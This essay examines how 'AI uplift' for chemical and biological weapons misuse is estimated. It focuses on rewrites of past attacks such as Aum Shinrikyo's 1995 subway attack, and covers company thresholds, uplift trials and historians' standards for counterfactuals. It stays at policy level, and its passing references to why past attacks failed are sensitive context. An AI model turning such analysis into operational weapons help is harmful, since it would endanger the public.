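# Estimating AI uplift by rewriting past incidents: what makes such an estimate credible

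## What is an AI uplift estimate, and why look to past incidents for one?

An AI uplift estimate is a judgement of how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The term comes up mostly in discussions of misuse, such as the worry that a chatbot might help someone build a weapon they couldn't have built alone. AI companies use these estimates to decide what protections a new model needs. Researchers usually base them on tests and experiments, but some writers use past incidents instead. They take a real attack, imagine that the attackers had an AI system, and estimate how much more harm the attack would have done. This kind of retelling, which changes one thing about a real incident, is a rewrite. Rewrites are easy to produce, and nobody can rerun the past to check them, so readers need another way to tell good ones from bad ones.

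### A difference between two situations

Uplift compares a person who has AI with a baseline, which is the situation without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the idea to harm: they want to know what a determined user gains from an advanced model over and above search engines, open documents and ordinary software. Their proposed measure is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

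so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. Subtracting one figure from the other is just as legitimate, and the two methods can rank the same results differently.

A made-up, harmless example shows how much an uplift estimate depends on the set-up. Suppose a hundred people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf using a search engine, and another hundred try using a chatbot.

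| User and task | Baseline | Successes per 100, baseline | Successes per 100, chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner bakes a loaf | Search engine | 40 | 50 | +10 | 1.25 |
| Beginner bakes a loaf | No help at all | 10 | 50 | +40 | 5 |
| Beginner bakes a loaf | A friend who bakes | 70 | 50 | −20 | 0.71 |
| Professional bakes a loaf | Search engine | 95 | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| Beginner writes out a sound recipe | Search engine | 80 | 96 | +16 | 1.2 |

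The chatbot is the same in every row. It helps beginners a little compared with a search engine and enormously compared with no help at all, but they do worse with it than with a knowledgeable friend. The professional gains nothing from it. Writing out a recipe is a different task from baking because it needs no feel for dough. On that task, the chatbot raises the number of successes by more than in the first row, but by a slightly smaller ratio.

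The second row matters because Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be designed to detect. In the table, the choice of baseline alone can move the result from 1.25 to 5.

If nobody succeeds without help, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag that the system has made a previously incapable person capable, and so as grounds for the closest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is reasonable as a flag but poor as a measurement, because going from no successes to one in a hundred gives the same result as going from none to a hundred in a hundred. Someone who rewrites a failed attack is usually claiming this kind of change, in which AI enables people to do something they could not do before.

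Any claim of uplift depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The "if" part is called the antecedent and the "then" part is called the consequent. In "if this beginner had had a chatbot, the loaf would have risen", the antecedent is having the chatbot and the consequent is the loaf rising. Nobody can observe the same attempt both with and without the chatbot. An experiment with two hundred bakers gets around this by comparing two similar groups. A rewrite has only one real attempt, so its author has to imagine the alternative.

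### Why companies and governments want the figure

The large AI developers have published policies that tie protections to what a model can help people do beyond what they could do without it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A model at this level needs stronger security, and it needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it.

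OpenAI also uses the comparison to choose which dangers to track. One of its criteria is that a harm be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already cause it at the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same people.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets a similar threshold in different terms in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. A separate threshold concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

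So the two companies are asking slightly different questions. Anthropic's example baseline for expert teams includes chatbots, unlike OpenAI's baseline for novices. Anthropic's wording also covers deployment, while OpenAI's covers only creation. This difference matters for any past group that made something but failed to use it as planned. Neither company's wording includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

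The wording may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023. It said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The immediate reasons concerned cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the biological threshold in November, when it placed its GPT-6.2 models at the High level, according to its safety report as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

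Governments have an interest because their rules rely on the same kind of evidence. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Company policies came first and served as a foundation for all three laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A vague idea of uplift in a company document can therefore carry over into law.

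### The other ways of getting an estimate

Testers can give the model questions or tasks and compare its score with that of human experts. Researchers can run an uplift trial, an experiment in which everyone attempts the same task, some with the AI system and others with only the baseline tools. They can also ask specialists to forecast how much AI will change the likelihood of an attack.

Tests of the model are the quickest of these, and companies rely on them heavily. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September. The model scored about 56% on one set of virology questions, above the 31% threshold that OpenAI had derived from the scores of strong human virologists. It passed the threshold on three of the four tests, but on one of those three it passed only after OpenAI counted its refusals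 to answer as correct answers. No novices took part, so the tests show the model's knowledge but don't measure what a beginner could do with its help. OpenAI therefore describes the High rating as a precaution and acknowledges that further studies with people in real laboratories might overturn it.

OpenAI had taken the same approach with an earlier product, applying the High safeguards while acknowledging in its *ChatGPT agent* report that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Newer kinds of test may not even have a set threshold. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory exercise for which the company had not yet decided what level of uplift would be concerning.

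One weakness of forecasts is that forecasters disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, which found that biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds.

Uplift trials come closest to the definition because they measure both sides of the comparison. They have a different limitation, which largely explains why people turn to past incidents.

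### Why past incidents attract writers

No trial can enrol real attackers or ask anyone to carry out a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues rule out "live-fire" experiments on ethical grounds and recommend proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that resemble the dangerous task. They accept that success at a proxy does not always predict success at the real task. The participants also stand in for real attackers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials and discussed 16 studies with them, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. Most of the studies recruited whoever was easy to reach through partner organisations or social media, and half had no more than about 110 participants. A volunteer who gives up some evenings for a study may be more or less capable than someone who has spent years and a fortune trying to hurt people.

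AI is also now part of so many everyday tools, as Paskov and colleagues observe, that it has become difficult to specify a control group without it. An attack from before chatbots avoids this problem because the people involved certainly had no AI.

Statistics on real attacks can replace experiments for computer intrusions, because there have been a great many, both successful and failed. But there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, as Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Chemical attacks by private groups are also rare. Averages mean little with so few cases that differ so much, so the natural approach is to study one case closely.

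A close study of a past incident offers things that a trial lacks. The people involved had a motive, and motive matters a lot. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet hardly any of those graduates have attacked anyone. A real group also had a budget, members who quarrelled or made mistakes, and police who might notice it. It had to get through every stage of a plot, whereas most tests of AI models concentrate on designing and producing a dangerous agent. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that runs such tests, says the operational side is less well understood.

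In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic said it had only a limited understanding of who the likely attackers are and what they can do, partly because governments restrict the relevant information. It was also unsure how uplift in an evaluation carries over to the real world. A well-documented past attack seems to help with both problems, because it involved real attackers and much of its history is public.

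These are good reasons to read case histories but weaker reasons to trust a rewrite of one, because everything that makes the case valuable (the motive, the money, the setbacks) comes from the real incident. The version with AI is as imaginary as it would be in a story about invented people, and the real detail around it can make that easy to forget.

### The bare form of the argument

Without its detail, a rewrite usually comes down to this:

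1. The group failed for want of X.
2. AI supplies X.
3. So, with AI, the group would have succeeded.

X may be knowledge, practical skill, organisation or the ability to escape detection. "Failed" often means only that the group did less harm than it intended, as in the example writers use most often, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway. The antecedent is that the group had AI, and the consequent is that it succeeded. The argument can fail at three points.

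The first line, the cause of failure, is a claim about history and may be wrong. Groups that fail tend to have many problems at once, and a writer thinking about AI will notice the ones AI might fix. Batalis doubts that anyone can yet tell from so few cases whether a lack of knowledge or something else holds people back from biological weapons. If a group fell apart because its members distrusted each other, better instructions would not have addressed the cause.

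**The supply of X.** This claim is about whether a particular AI system would have supplied X to particular people in a form they could use. A model that has the knowledge may refuse to share it, or may share it with someone who cannot use it. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from their models, the models generally made experts faster and tended to confuse novices. The definition of uplift creates a further difficulty. If X was already available from a library or a consultant, the group failed even though it could have obtained X, and the writer has to explain why people who did not look for it there would have asked an AI model for it and taken the answer seriously.

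Even if the group failed because it lacked X, and AI would have supplied X, the group might still have been stopped by a later obstacle. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions one possible obstacle, physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials, though it adds that such barriers are not absolute. A chatbot can't provide that access by answering questions. The third line holds only if X was all the group lacked, which is hard to establish because a group that stopped at the first obstacle leaves little evidence about later ones.

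Suppose the baker's loaf needs good dough, the right rising time and a properly heated oven, and that a beginner has an even chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of a good loaf is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If a chatbot guarantees good dough, the chance rises to one in four, a worthwhile uplift ratio of 2. But the claim "with a chatbot, the loaf would have risen" would still be false three times out of four. A rewritten incident that ends in "would have succeeded" therefore claims far more than uplift. Even if it ends in "would have been more likely to succeed", it needs to account for the other steps, such as heating the oven, before anyone can say how much more likely.

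## Who has published such rewrites, and what do they claim?

The best-known published rewrites make a weaker claim than the bare argument. They say that AI might have helped a past group, or that it could let a similar group do more harm, but none gives a probability that the old attack would have gone differently. Most are a sentence or a paragraph in a work about something else, and nearly all concern Aum Shinrikyo. Several recall what the cult did and then discuss what other people might do with AI now or later, without putting AI into the past at all.

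Some authors use a past case to illustrate a danger for which they have other evidence, so their argument would be just as strong without it. Others use the case as a premise, and their conclusion loses support if they have the history wrong. It would be unfair to hold a one-line illustration to a historian's standards, but any factual claim in it can still be wrong.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses a past incident only as an illustration. Its chapter on malicious use opens with the Tokyo subway attack, then makes the general point that AI could be "a formidable tool" for people with such intentions. It makes no claim about what the cult behind the attack would have done with AI. Where the paper imagines an attack with AI, it does so in a separate story labeled hypothetical.

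### Sandbrink's four cases

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, published the most detailed set of rewrites in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). Sandbrink separates the risks of language models, the technology behind chatbots, from those of specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological material. The rewrites all appear in the part on language models.

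Two of the rewrites give AI to Seiichi Endo, Aum's lead scientist. One hypothesis is that the cult's toxin programme failed because Endo misunderstood a basic fact about the agent. When tested in June 2023, ChatGPT readily explained the missing point. Sandbrink concludes only that a chatbot could give helpful information to potential bioterrorists, and he acknowledges in the same sentence that Aum also failed for other reasons.

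This is the only rewrite that comes with a check of whether a named model could supply what was missing. The check is limited because the tester knew about the gap but Endo, on this hypothesis, did not, and people rarely ask about a mistake they don't know they are making. Sandbrink responds that language models, unlike search engines, can provide information the user didn't think to ask for.

The other Endo rewrite is about skill. Endo failed at a laboratory step in the cult's anthrax programme even though he had the relevant written protocols. Sandbrink thinks he "might have succeeded" with an AI laboratory assistant that gave tailored instructions and helped when things went wrong. In 2023 this assistant was still a future product. The baseline is unusually clear because Endo already had the protocols, so any uplift would have to come from the interactive help. The claimed outcome is also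 modest, as it is success at one step and not a working weapon. Sandbrink calls tacit knowledge a crucial open question for this kind of claim. He expects an AI assistant to help little with manual skills such as handling a pipette, and more with undocumented tricks that an expert could put into words.

Sandbrink gives the remaining two cases half a sentence each. Language models might have helped Rauf Ahmed, an al-Qaeda scientist who specialized in food production, learn about possible agents. They could also have helped Iraq's weapons researchers get past a production problem. Later in the article, though, Sandbrink writes that Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation. Better production advice might have eased the doubts about whether the weapons would work, but it would not have reduced the fear of retaliation.

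Sandbrink describes the risks in the article as "still largely speculative". He leaves open whether 2023 language models taught this material any better than a search engine, and calls for controlled studies to find out. Without that comparison, his examples show that AI could have supplied something useful, but they don't show uplift.

### A rewrite at the head of an experiment

The think tank RAND ran such a study, and its report opens with a rewrite. The first version appeared in October 2023. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* quotes the researchers' claims that attempts such as Aum's "failed because of a lack of understanding of the bacterium" and that existing advances in AI "may contain the capability to swiftly bridge such knowledge gaps". Fischer-Lauder (2023) quotes the report's broader claim that past biological attacks that failed for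 lack of information "might succeed" in a world where AI tools can supply it. Together these claims come close to the bare argument.

The final version, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), is more cautious about AI. It keeps the historical half of the passage but now says "there is concern" that AI systems may be able to bridge such gaps, and it drops the word "swiftly".

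Their experiment tested the concern without using Aum. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario one team had only the internet, while two teams had the internet and a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan. Experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores as a geometric mean:

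viability = √(biological score × operational score).

A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets a 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. Biological knowledge therefore could not make up for a hopeless operation, and the sentence about Aum leaves out this possibility.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. This is weak evidence against their rewrite. The study was small, it used chatbots from the summer of 2023, and the researchers thought that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. It also assessed plans, while part of Aum's trouble was carrying out its plans. But the researchers did treat their opening claim as a question to investigate, writing that their approach was not about letting participants "merely generate compelling narratives".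 None of their findings depends on what happened to Aum.

### From the cult to "similar groups"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the 2023 overview that retold the subway attack without a rewrite. In 2025, he and two co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed treating advanced AI as a matter of national security in *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the same attack and then continues, "With AI assistance, similar groups could achieve far more devastating results."

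The sentence doesn't specify an AI model or a date. Besides adding AI, it changes the people and the weapon. The subway attack was chemical, but the authors go on to discuss AI help with pathogens. A reader can't tell how much of the extra devastation comes from AI and how much from the switch to a weapon that can spread by itself.

In the RAND report, Mouton and colleagues present Aum as a group that failed because it didn't understand its biological agent. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a group that managed a deadly chemical attack with "limited expertise". Both descriptions could be accurate, since Aum had separate biological and chemical programmes, but they have different implications for AI uplift. Better advice might have turned the biological failure into a success, but if limited expertise was enough for the chemical attack, better advice could only have made that attack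 worse. Hendrycks and colleagues use Aum as an illustration, and their evidence for AI's contribution is that some models without safeguards beat experts on virology tests.

At the end of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which uses a past attacker quite differently. It examines a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work for an attack. Brent and McKelvey use the case to challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is an important barrier, and argue that AI models can put the essentials of such work into words. The case is a premise of their argument rather than an illustration, but it isn't a rewrite, because they don't change what happened. They therefore don't have to imagine an alternative history, but they do have to generalise from one man to others, and from chemistry to biology. His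 success also shows how much a determined person could do at the baseline, without AI.

### Amodei and Transformer

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei names three examples of people or groups with both the ability and the wish to do great harm: the Unabomber Theodore Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who "seems to have" been behind the 2001 anthrax letters, and Aum Shinrikyo. He writes that none of them used a contagious agent because even they could not obtain one. He worries that "a genius in everyone's pocket could remove that barrier".

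The genius goes to the public, in particular to the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill but lacks skill or discipline, and not to any of the three. Most of the essay is about a future AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, though Amodei also thinks that current language models may be approaching the knowledge needed. He comes closest to a rewrite in a footnote, where he writes that Endo tried to produce biological agents but, as of 1995, lacked "enough expertise and resources", and that the bar has already fallen and language models could lower it further. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but the leader was Shoko Asahara.) It is easier to see how a language model would supply the missing expertise than the missing resources.

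The three cases give some support to Amodei's argument that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person and that AI would make ability common. One objection is that many known terrorists were fairly well educated. He replies that the people who succeed at hard attacks will be capable, even if most people who want to attack are not. This is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on an alternative version of 1995.

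Amodei writes at the start of the essay that nothing in it is meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He later sounds firmer, for instance when he writes that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive", though this follows only if everyone has access to genius-level AI. He thinks the best objection is that disturbed people may not use the ability even if they get it, and he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible.

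Amodei reports in the essay that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed language models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. These were tests of current models, so they don't imply that Aum would have been two or three times as likely to succeed.

In February 2026 Transformer went further and imagined the cult itself having AI. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told the publication that Aum had not worked out where and how to release its nerve agent. With help from today's language models and AI agents, the article continues, "maybe Aum Shinrikyo wouldn't have fumbled" the release. In this version Aum lacked operational planning, which Sandbrink and RAND hardly touch in their rewrites. Just before this, the article mentions that the attack as originally planned could have killed hundreds of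 people and potentially thousands, but it does not claim that AI would have caused that many deaths. It uses Aum as an illustration in a survey that mostly stresses how little anyone knows.

### What the claims have in common

| Source | Who gets AI | Which AI | What else changes | Claimed outcome | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbrink | Aum's lead scientist | ChatGPT, June 2023 | Nothing stated | Helpful information | "could" |
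| Sandbrink | Aum's lead scientist | Future laboratory assistant | Nothing stated | Success at one laboratory step | "might have" |
| Sandbrink | Al-Qaeda scientist | Language models in general | Nothing stated | Learning about possible agents | "might have" |
| Sandbrink | Iraq's weapons researchers | Language models in general | Nothing stated | Solving a production problem | "could have" |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 version | Groups that lack information, as Aum did | Existing advances in AI | Nothing stated | Knowledge gap closed, attack succeeds | "may", "might" |
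| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Similar groups" | None specified | The group and the type of weapon | "Far more devastating results" | "could" |
| Amodei | Everyone | Mainly a future system | The people, the period and the type of weapon | Barrier to contagious agents removed | "could" |
| Transformer | Aum | Models and agents of early 2026 | Nothing stated | A better-executed release | "maybe" |

"Nothing stated" does not mean that nothing else would have changed. It means that the author didn't discuss it.

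Nearly all the caution in these passages is about AI rather than history. Mouton and colleagues write that earlier attempts "failed because of" a lack of understanding, and Amodei states without qualification what Endo lacked. Sandbrink is the partial exception, since he describes the misunderstanding in the toxin programme as one hypothesised factor among others. Hedging a claim about AI does not correct a mistake about the history.

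Accounts differ even on how much harm the subway attack did. The 2023 overview gives 13 deaths and 5,800 people "seriously injured". Hendrycks and colleagues give 13 deaths and over 5,000 injured, Amodei gives 14 deaths and hundreds injured, and Transformer gives 14 deaths and 50 severe injuries. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of injury. But estimating how much worse AI would have made the attack requires settling on how bad it was.

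People who repeat a claim can also drop its hedges. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough for Advanced AI* describes the subway attack and reports Amodei as suggesting that a genius in everyone's pocket would remove the barrier to "such an attack", or to deadlier ones. Amodei had written "could", and he meant the barrier that kept Aum from using contagious agents, which had not prevented the subway attack. Dark Reading introduced RAND's "may contain the capability" by saying that, according to RAND, the usefulness of language models for such crimes "would not be trivial".

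### A reply to the sceptics

The newest case is a full-length argument based on Aum, which Marshall and Juelich published on 20 November 2026 in War on the Rocks, a national security website. Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026) summarises it for Russian readers in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"). The article responds to a common view among police and security specialists that Aum's failure to develop a biological weapon is a sign that people exaggerate the risk of bioterrorism. The cult had money, facilities, scientifically trained members and leaders willing to kill on a large scale, so the sceptics ask what terrorist group could succeed if Aum couldn't.

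Marshall and Juelich reply that Aum's members may well have lacked the particular knowledge the task required, even though some were biologists. They also argue, drawing on research by Richard Danzig and colleagues and on interviews with former members, that the cult's structure and secrecy kept it from using knowledge in important decisions. Future groups with AI might therefore not repeat its mistakes.

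The sceptics also generalise from the past, at least as boldly, because they infer every other group's prospects from one group's failure. To answer them, Marshall and Juelich need to show only that Aum was a poor test of what a capable group could do, not that Aum would have succeeded with AI. The further claim, that AI would help future groups avoid the same mistakes, is harder to support, and the organisational evidence supports both sides. A chatbot might answer a question that a secretive colleague would not, but a leader who ignores his own scientists may also ignore a chatbot.

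### Why cyberattacks are missing

Published rewrites of cyberattacks are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues come close when they mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as the kind of operation that only states or highly skilled specialists can now manage. They write that AI "could democratize this capability". But Stuxnet succeeded, and they imagine other people with its makers' abilities rather than its makers with AI.

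Such rewrites are probably scarce in cybersecurity because writers there have less need to imagine what attackers would do with AI. Amodei points out that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including large-scale espionage on behalf of a state. Writers can therefore study what AI adds to an intrusion in cases where the attackers had it.

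## What standards have scholars set for historical "what if" claims?

Historians, political scientists and philosophers debated "what if" claims long before anyone used them to estimate AI uplift. Their standards apply both to a rewrite's claim about what AI would have changed and to its explanation of why the real attack failed, because that explanation is also a "what if" claim. For example, when RAND's researchers wrote that earlier attempts "failed because of" a lack of understanding, they implied that a group with better understanding would have done better.

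### Why history can't avoid counterfactuals

To say that A caused B is partly to say what would have happened without A. Calling slavery a cause of the American Civil War implies that without slavery there would probably have been no war, or a different one. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, quotes the sociologist Max Weber: "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones". The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1991 article that researchers in his field who study a handful of wars or revolutions have too few cases for statistics, so they often compare the real case with an imagined one in which the supposed cause was missing.

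Having more cases helps, but researchers still need counterfactuals. A statistical comparison can mislead if a factor it leaves out varies with the supposed cause. To rule that out, a researcher has to ask what would have happened if that factor had been different. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, credits this point to Fearon and adds that even opponents of counterfactuals use them. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games", yet he also argued that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him.

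Some counterfactuals are well supported by evidence. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, the agency asked a team of specialists how it might have caught him earlier. As Lebow describes it, they imagined procedures the agency could have had in place and considered which would have caught him, given what they knew about his personality, his motives and his handlers' methods. This rewrite of a real security incident had a fairly sound basis, because the team knew Ames's behaviour in detail and changed only the precautions around him.

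### Goodman's match

Even with good evidence about the past, anyone who imagines one fact changed must decide which other facts to keep. In 1947, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the example of a match to show how hard this is.

A dry, well-made match lies unstruck in a room with plenty of oxygen. It seems obvious that if someone had struck it, it would have lit. Striking a match doesn't guarantee a flame, so this claim relies on other facts (the match was dry, there was oxygen) and on a general law about how such matches behave. But it is also a fact that the match did not light, and someone could assume that fact instead of the dryness. A well-made match that doesn't light when struck in oxygen must be damp, so the same law then implies that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry.

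Nobody believes this, but it is difficult to state the rule that excludes it. Goodman called the facts that may stay in the story "cotenable" with the antecedent. The dryness of the match is cotenable with striking it, because striking a match doesn't make it damp. Its failure to light is not. Put more exactly:

- "If A, then C" holds when A, the laws of nature and some facts cotenable with A together imply C.
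- A fact S is cotenable with A when it is not the case that S would have been false if A had been true.

Goodman saw that this is circular, because the definition of cotenability contains a counterfactual, the kind of statement it was supposed to help explain. To find out whether the match would have stayed dry, one needs other facts that are cotenable with striking it, and checking those takes further counterfactuals, without end. People can still judge the match example because they know what striking a match does, but they know much less about what follows when a different person wins an election.

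*The Method of Thought Experiments* (2024) discusses a political example from the philosopher David Lewis:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first sentence is easy to accept because people still take it as known that somebody killed Kennedy. The second is doubtful because Kennedy's death depended on Oswald, so once people imagine that Oswald didn't kill him, they no longer assume that anyone did.

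Learning that something didn't happen also changes probabilities differently from supposing that it hadn't. Imagine a badly informed person who finds three possibilities equally likely: Oswald killed Kennedy, nobody did, or someone else did. If this person learns that Oswald didn't do it, the two remaining possibilities rise to ½ each. If they instead suppose that Oswald *had not* done it, Lewis's method moves the whole third that belonged to Oswald to whichever alternative is most similar to it. If that is the one in which nobody kills Kennedy, its probability rises to ⅔ and the other stays at ⅓. The result depends entirely on a judgement of similarity, and a believer in a second gunman would judge it differently. Lewis's method makes this disagreement more precise but can't resolve it.

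### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

Working historians need something more practical than a definition. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. Veli Virmajoki, a philosopher of history, goes through them in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) and objects to several.

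Clarity means specifying the antecedent (what is changed) and the consequent (what would follow), and changing one cause at a time. Suppose someone asks how Finland would have fared in the 1940s if the Soviet Union had not attacked it in 1939. Finland gave up territory after that war and later fought alongside Germany. The question doesn't specify whether either event still happens, and the answer depends heavily on both. An author may keep or drop these events, but readers need to know which.

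The criterion of cotenability requires the principles that connect the antecedent to the consequent to be consistent with each other and with the antecedent. Lebow gives an example of a counterfactual that undermines itself. John F. Kennedy, who narrowly beat Richard Nixon in the 1960 presidential election, responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 with a blockade. The counterfactual is that Nixon, who was more hawkish, would have bombed the missiles if he had been president. But the same hawkishness might well have led him to send American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to send missiles to, and so no reason for an air strike.

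Tetlock and Belkin use an example from economic history. Robert Fogel argued that without railroads the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society with the technology to build cars that early would almost certainly have built railroads too.

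Virmajoki thinks it is a mistake to require that the antecedent fit the connecting principles. If a bacterial culture doubles every hour and has reached 4,000 cells, it could not have had 8,000 at that moment, but we can still calculate that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. The objection is fair when the calculation is that simple, but it doesn't help Fogel's argument about the engine, where the same inventiveness has to be present for cars and absent for railroads.

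The minimal-rewrite rule is that a counterfactual should alter as few well-established facts as possible. A counterfactual in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives his visit to Sarajevo in 1914 follows the rule well. Gavrilo Princip got his chance to kill him because the front of the archduke's procession took a wrong turn and the car stopped close to Princip. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have lived, and nothing earlier in European history would need to change. A counterfactual that gives Napoleon missiles badly breaks the rule. An author would have to invent a different history of technology, and would have no similar case from which to learn what Napoleon would do with the missiles.

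The rule also applies to the steps after the antecedent. Tetlock and Belkin reject the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet Union had not put missiles there. American leaders did not intend to invade and had rejected the idea because of its drawbacks.

Another standard is consistency with well-established theory. Many people have said that Britain and France could have restrained Hitler in the 1930s by showing that they were willing to fight, a claim that relies on the theory that strength and resolve deter aggressors. The claim doesn't rest on theory alone, because historians have also searched German documents for the point after which deterrence could no longer have worked on Hitler. But most theories of politics are more contested than this standard assumes. Tetlock and Belkin found it "disturbing" that each school of thought could produce its own favourite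 counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less troubled, and suggests using several theories to map the range of possible pasts. That is a good way to explore a question, but a reader who wants to know which of those pasts was likely still has to choose between the theories.

Consistency with statistical patterns raises a similar difficulty. The claim that a democratic Germany would not have gone to war with France in 1914 rests mainly on the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, and critics have questioned the samples, the definitions and the role of other variables behind that finding. Where the pattern is solid, a counterfactual can be quite exact. Lebow explains how the historian Jay Winter estimated the number of British men of each age killed by the First World War. Winter used pre-war life-insurance data to project what death rates would have been without a war, then compared them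 with the actual rates. The projection covers only a few years and draws on records of a great many lives.

Projectability is meant to separate real regularities from accidental ones. A principle is projectable if its predictions can be checked against other real observations and prove correct. For example, every American president elected in 1840, 1860, 1880 and so on up to 1960 died in office. Someone could use this pattern to argue that Nixon would have died in office if he had won in 1960. But the pattern failed when Ronald Reagan, elected in 1980, survived a shooting and served two full terms.

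The criterion also has more serious uses. After the missile crisis, former Kennedy officials and many scholars believed that Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had acted more decisively beforehand. If that is right, Khrushchev must have doubted Kennedy's resolve, so historians can test the claim by looking for evidence that he did. According to Lebow, evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggests that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships.

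A failed check doesn't always show which assumption was wrong. Virmajoki's commentary mentions that astronomers using Newton's theory predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus because they didn't know about Neptune. Historical claims rely on many more background assumptions than this prediction did, so defenders of a principle can keep it after a bad result by blaming one of those assumptions instead.

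### Lebow's objections and his own list

Lebow, who co-wrote a chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's book, considers many of the published criteria unrealistic and too restrictive. In his view, international relations has no generally accepted theories, so requiring counterfactuals to follow from good theory either excludes almost all of them or lets each school approve its own. During the Cold War, American specialists were split between an "expansionist" and a "defensive" theory of Soviet policy, and neither side had stated its theory in a form that evidence could refute. The most believable small changes to history also tend to be events that no theory of politics covers, such as illnesses, accidents, undelivered messages and wrong turns.

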